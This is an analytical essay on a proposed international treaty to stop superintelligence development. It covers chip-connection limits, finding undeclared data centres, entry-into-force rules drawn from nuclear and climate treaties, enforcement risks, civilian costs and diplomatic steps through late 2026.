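Limiting the connections between chips may be quicker. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that only run a model to answer text questions exchange far less. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. This would require no access to the model's code and only minor changes to existing equipment. But it might block harmless uses that need a fast connection, such as making video.

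The group of 128 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example is too large for the later draft treaty. If each chip ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. Inspectors enforcing the draft would have to use smaller groups or combine this method with another.

#### Finding what nobody declared

Finding a hidden site is harder. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and think a government could hide a site of that size. At that rate, the imaginary state's 1,000 chips would use the same power as 1,100 homes. A government could also spread a large training run over 20 such sites. If this cost 30 per cent more than using one site, a state that badly wanted the model would pay the extra.

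They expect searches for data centres to work best above about 50,000 chips and recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. The draft treaty suggests that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but that detection is uncertain below 1,000. In either case, enforcing the 16-chip limit would depend mostly on the honesty and competence of police and officials in the country where the chips are.

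Dealing with a state that hosts chips but has not joined the treaty falls mainly to intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart would reduce the number of such states in advance by using export controls to concentrate chips in fewer countries. A treaty would then need fewer governments to succeed, although countries cut off from chips might resent the controls and build their own chips. Scher and Thiergart also note that verification requires some participation by the state being monitored.

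Baker and colleagues say that national intelligence may be feasible without the target's cooperation, but that its effectiveness is unclear and third parties would struggle to check it. They also note that inspectors can treat a member's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections. Refusal is much weaker evidence when it comes from a non-member, which has refused entry to everyone from the start and may have other reasons for doing so.

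Most members would have to trust American or Chinese intelligence for the case against a state that stays out. The United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a small data centre is easier to misjudge than a weapons factory. The draft's offer of asylum to people who report hidden projects might therefore be among its more useful clauses, because other governments could examine a defector's account themselves.

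### How many states must join before it starts

The draft has no rule for when it would enter into force. Unless the negotiators agreed on one, every negotiating state would have to consent to be bound before the treaty took effect. That would be simple if only the United States and China had negotiated, but if 100 governments had taken part, any of them could delay it.

Older treaties offer three main alternatives.

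A treaty can list states that must all ratify before it takes effect, which assures each government that it won't be bound while an important rival stays out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A similar list for AI would let any state with a large data centre keep the treaty from taking effect, as in the ten-state example with a threshold of ten.

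The treaty has still been useful. Without waiting for the last ratifications, its supporters set up a preparatory body that runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Governments could likewise test methods for counting chips before any limit on training took effect.

To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Of the remaining industrialised countries, which together had about 64 per cent, only Russia, with about 17 per cent, could block the protocol on its own. Russia used this position to bargain before ratifying in late 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

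An AI treaty could require ratification by states with a set share of the world's compute before it takes effect. If the threshold were 55 per cent, any state with more than 45 per cent could block the treaty. The United States probably has that much, but China does not, so the treaty could take effect without China. A threshold of 95 per cent would make China's ratification necessary, but probably also that of some smaller states. Compute shares also change quickly, and governments would have to agree on them before inspections could confirm them. The Kyoto Protocol avoided these problems by using emissions from a past year, listed in an annex.

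A small founding group is the option closest to what Scher and colleagues have in mind. The United States and China would join first, then use their influence, chips and sanctions to bring in nearly everyone else. Two ratifications are easier to get than 44, and no small state could delay the start. But the two founders would already have written the rules, and states that had no part in writing them might join late or comply reluctantly.

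The export ban also depends on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean machines and memory chips and on Taiwanese factories, which the two founders don't control. Taiwan could not join as an ordinary party without a dispute with China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

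The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined these designs. It needed ratification by the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and any 40 other states, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. A comparable clause for AI could require ratification by the United States, China, the three other governments that control chipmaking equipment or memory, and a modest number of any other states. Each named state could still block the treaty, but without these five the ban on sales to hold-outs would have large gaps.

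The negotiators would also need to decide what happens if a founder leaves, because the draft has no clause that ends the agreement in that case. If the United States withdrew before the council had expanded, China would be its only member and could amend the treaty alone.

### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

The draft's limits, like the American threshold for rented chips, would weaken as methods improved. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored would need 67 days, instead of five years, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

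The draft bans research as well as training mainly because research could let developers get more ability from the same amount of compute. A perfect ban would make the limits hold for much longer, but Scher and colleagues do not expect one, so their draft has the technical body test new models to see how much ability a given amount of compute produces. The body can then lower the limits. Each reduction brings more chip owners under the treaty and requires more inspections. If progress continued for long enough, ordinary home computers could become powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

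A sudden discovery would be worse, because it could make the treaty's limits obsolete before the technical body noticed it. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, for example, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

A treaty in which states only promised not to build superintelligence would leave each government to decide whether its latest model came close, and inspectors would have nothing to measure. But a short treaty with general wording has no numbers to go out of date. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty has ever been amended. The details of Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections are in separate agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments negotiated new treaties when they wanted more detailed rules for space.

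General definitions also tend to cover too much. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need changing to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because banning only today's methods would encourage researchers to look for others.

It would probably be better to keep the main text short and put the numbers in annexes that a technical body can change. Scher and colleagues recognise this option and say they kept the figures in the articles mainly to make the proposal concrete. But using annexes moves the political problem to the body that controls them, because a government that trusted the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might not trust two rivals to choose the next one.

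### Could enforcement start a war?

The most serious objection to the draft is that it might cause the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent. A government that learns of a possible strike on its data centres may bury them, move them next to hospitals or threaten retaliation. If it has nuclear weapons, it could make that threat credible. The draft adds to the danger by presuming that any large unauthorised training run is an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption could apply to a non-member training a model to translate its national languages.

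Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force when they feel sufficiently threatened, whether or not a treaty mentions it. They cite the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, writing down the conditions for using force would make the threat clearer and harder to misuse. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which many experts consider plausible, is far worse than the risks of enforcement.

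The precedents are weaker than they look, and the paper partly acknowledges this when it says that precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it will work. Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons when they were bombed, and nobody bombed North Korea after it acquired them. The clause would therefore deter the states that are easiest to attack, but the hold-outs most able to build advanced AI may be able to deter the attacker. The clause would be more useful for relations between members, since China would have promised in advance not to retaliate for an American strike on a third country.

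How much risk is worth taking to enforce a treaty depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and experts disagree widely about that. Governments that put the danger at 10 per cent might accept Article XII, but those that put it near zero would see the article as a licence for two great powers to bomb other countries' computers. A treaty without the article would attract more members and could still ban sales to states that stay out. States that felt directly threatened would keep whatever right of self-defence they have now.

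### What civilian users would lose

The ban would also stop harmless and useful work, because nobody could train a general-purpose model that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, even one that might help doctors, teachers and scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up beneficial abilities, cost industry and investors money, and end the American lead. But people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for larger training runs.

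These exemptions would reduce the loss but create work for inspectors, because a company might ask for a medical exemption to develop something more general. Checking every application carefully would also delay the useful projects.

Inspections would give the technical body access to training code and data, which companies guard closely, and the body would also track researchers' employment. An authoritarian government might abuse such powers. The draft argues that an unregulated race would be worse, because it might give control of superintelligence to fewer than a dozen people. That may be true if superintelligence arrives soon, but it does not protect a researcher whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to question her. Independent courts could help in some countries, and the draft leaves such safeguards to each member.

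The burden would also fall unevenly. A country that has never trained a large model would give up little and gain easier access to chips, so it could join early. The United States and China would have to stop some of their most valuable projects.

### Where governments had got to by late 2026

Scher and colleagues describe gradual steps toward their treaty, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, tell each other in confidence about their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

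In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. This is among the earliest steps on this route, because talks alone do not oblige either side to limit or disclose anything. A more meaningful next step would be for each government to notify the other of large training runs. This would not require foreign inspectors, and each government could compare the other's reports with its own intelligence.

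The European Parliament went further in November 2026 and called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Its resolution cannot start negotiations by itself, because under the EU's treaties the Council of the EU authorises the Union to negotiate and the Parliament gives or withholds its consent at the end.

The nuclear model would also need adapting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised never to acquire any, in exchange for access to civilian technology and a commitment to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty that copied this division would let the leading states keep training advanced models, so the rest might well refuse to join. The American researchers' draft applies the same training limits to everyone, but only the United States and China would have the power to change them, and Europe would begin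 without a seat on the council.
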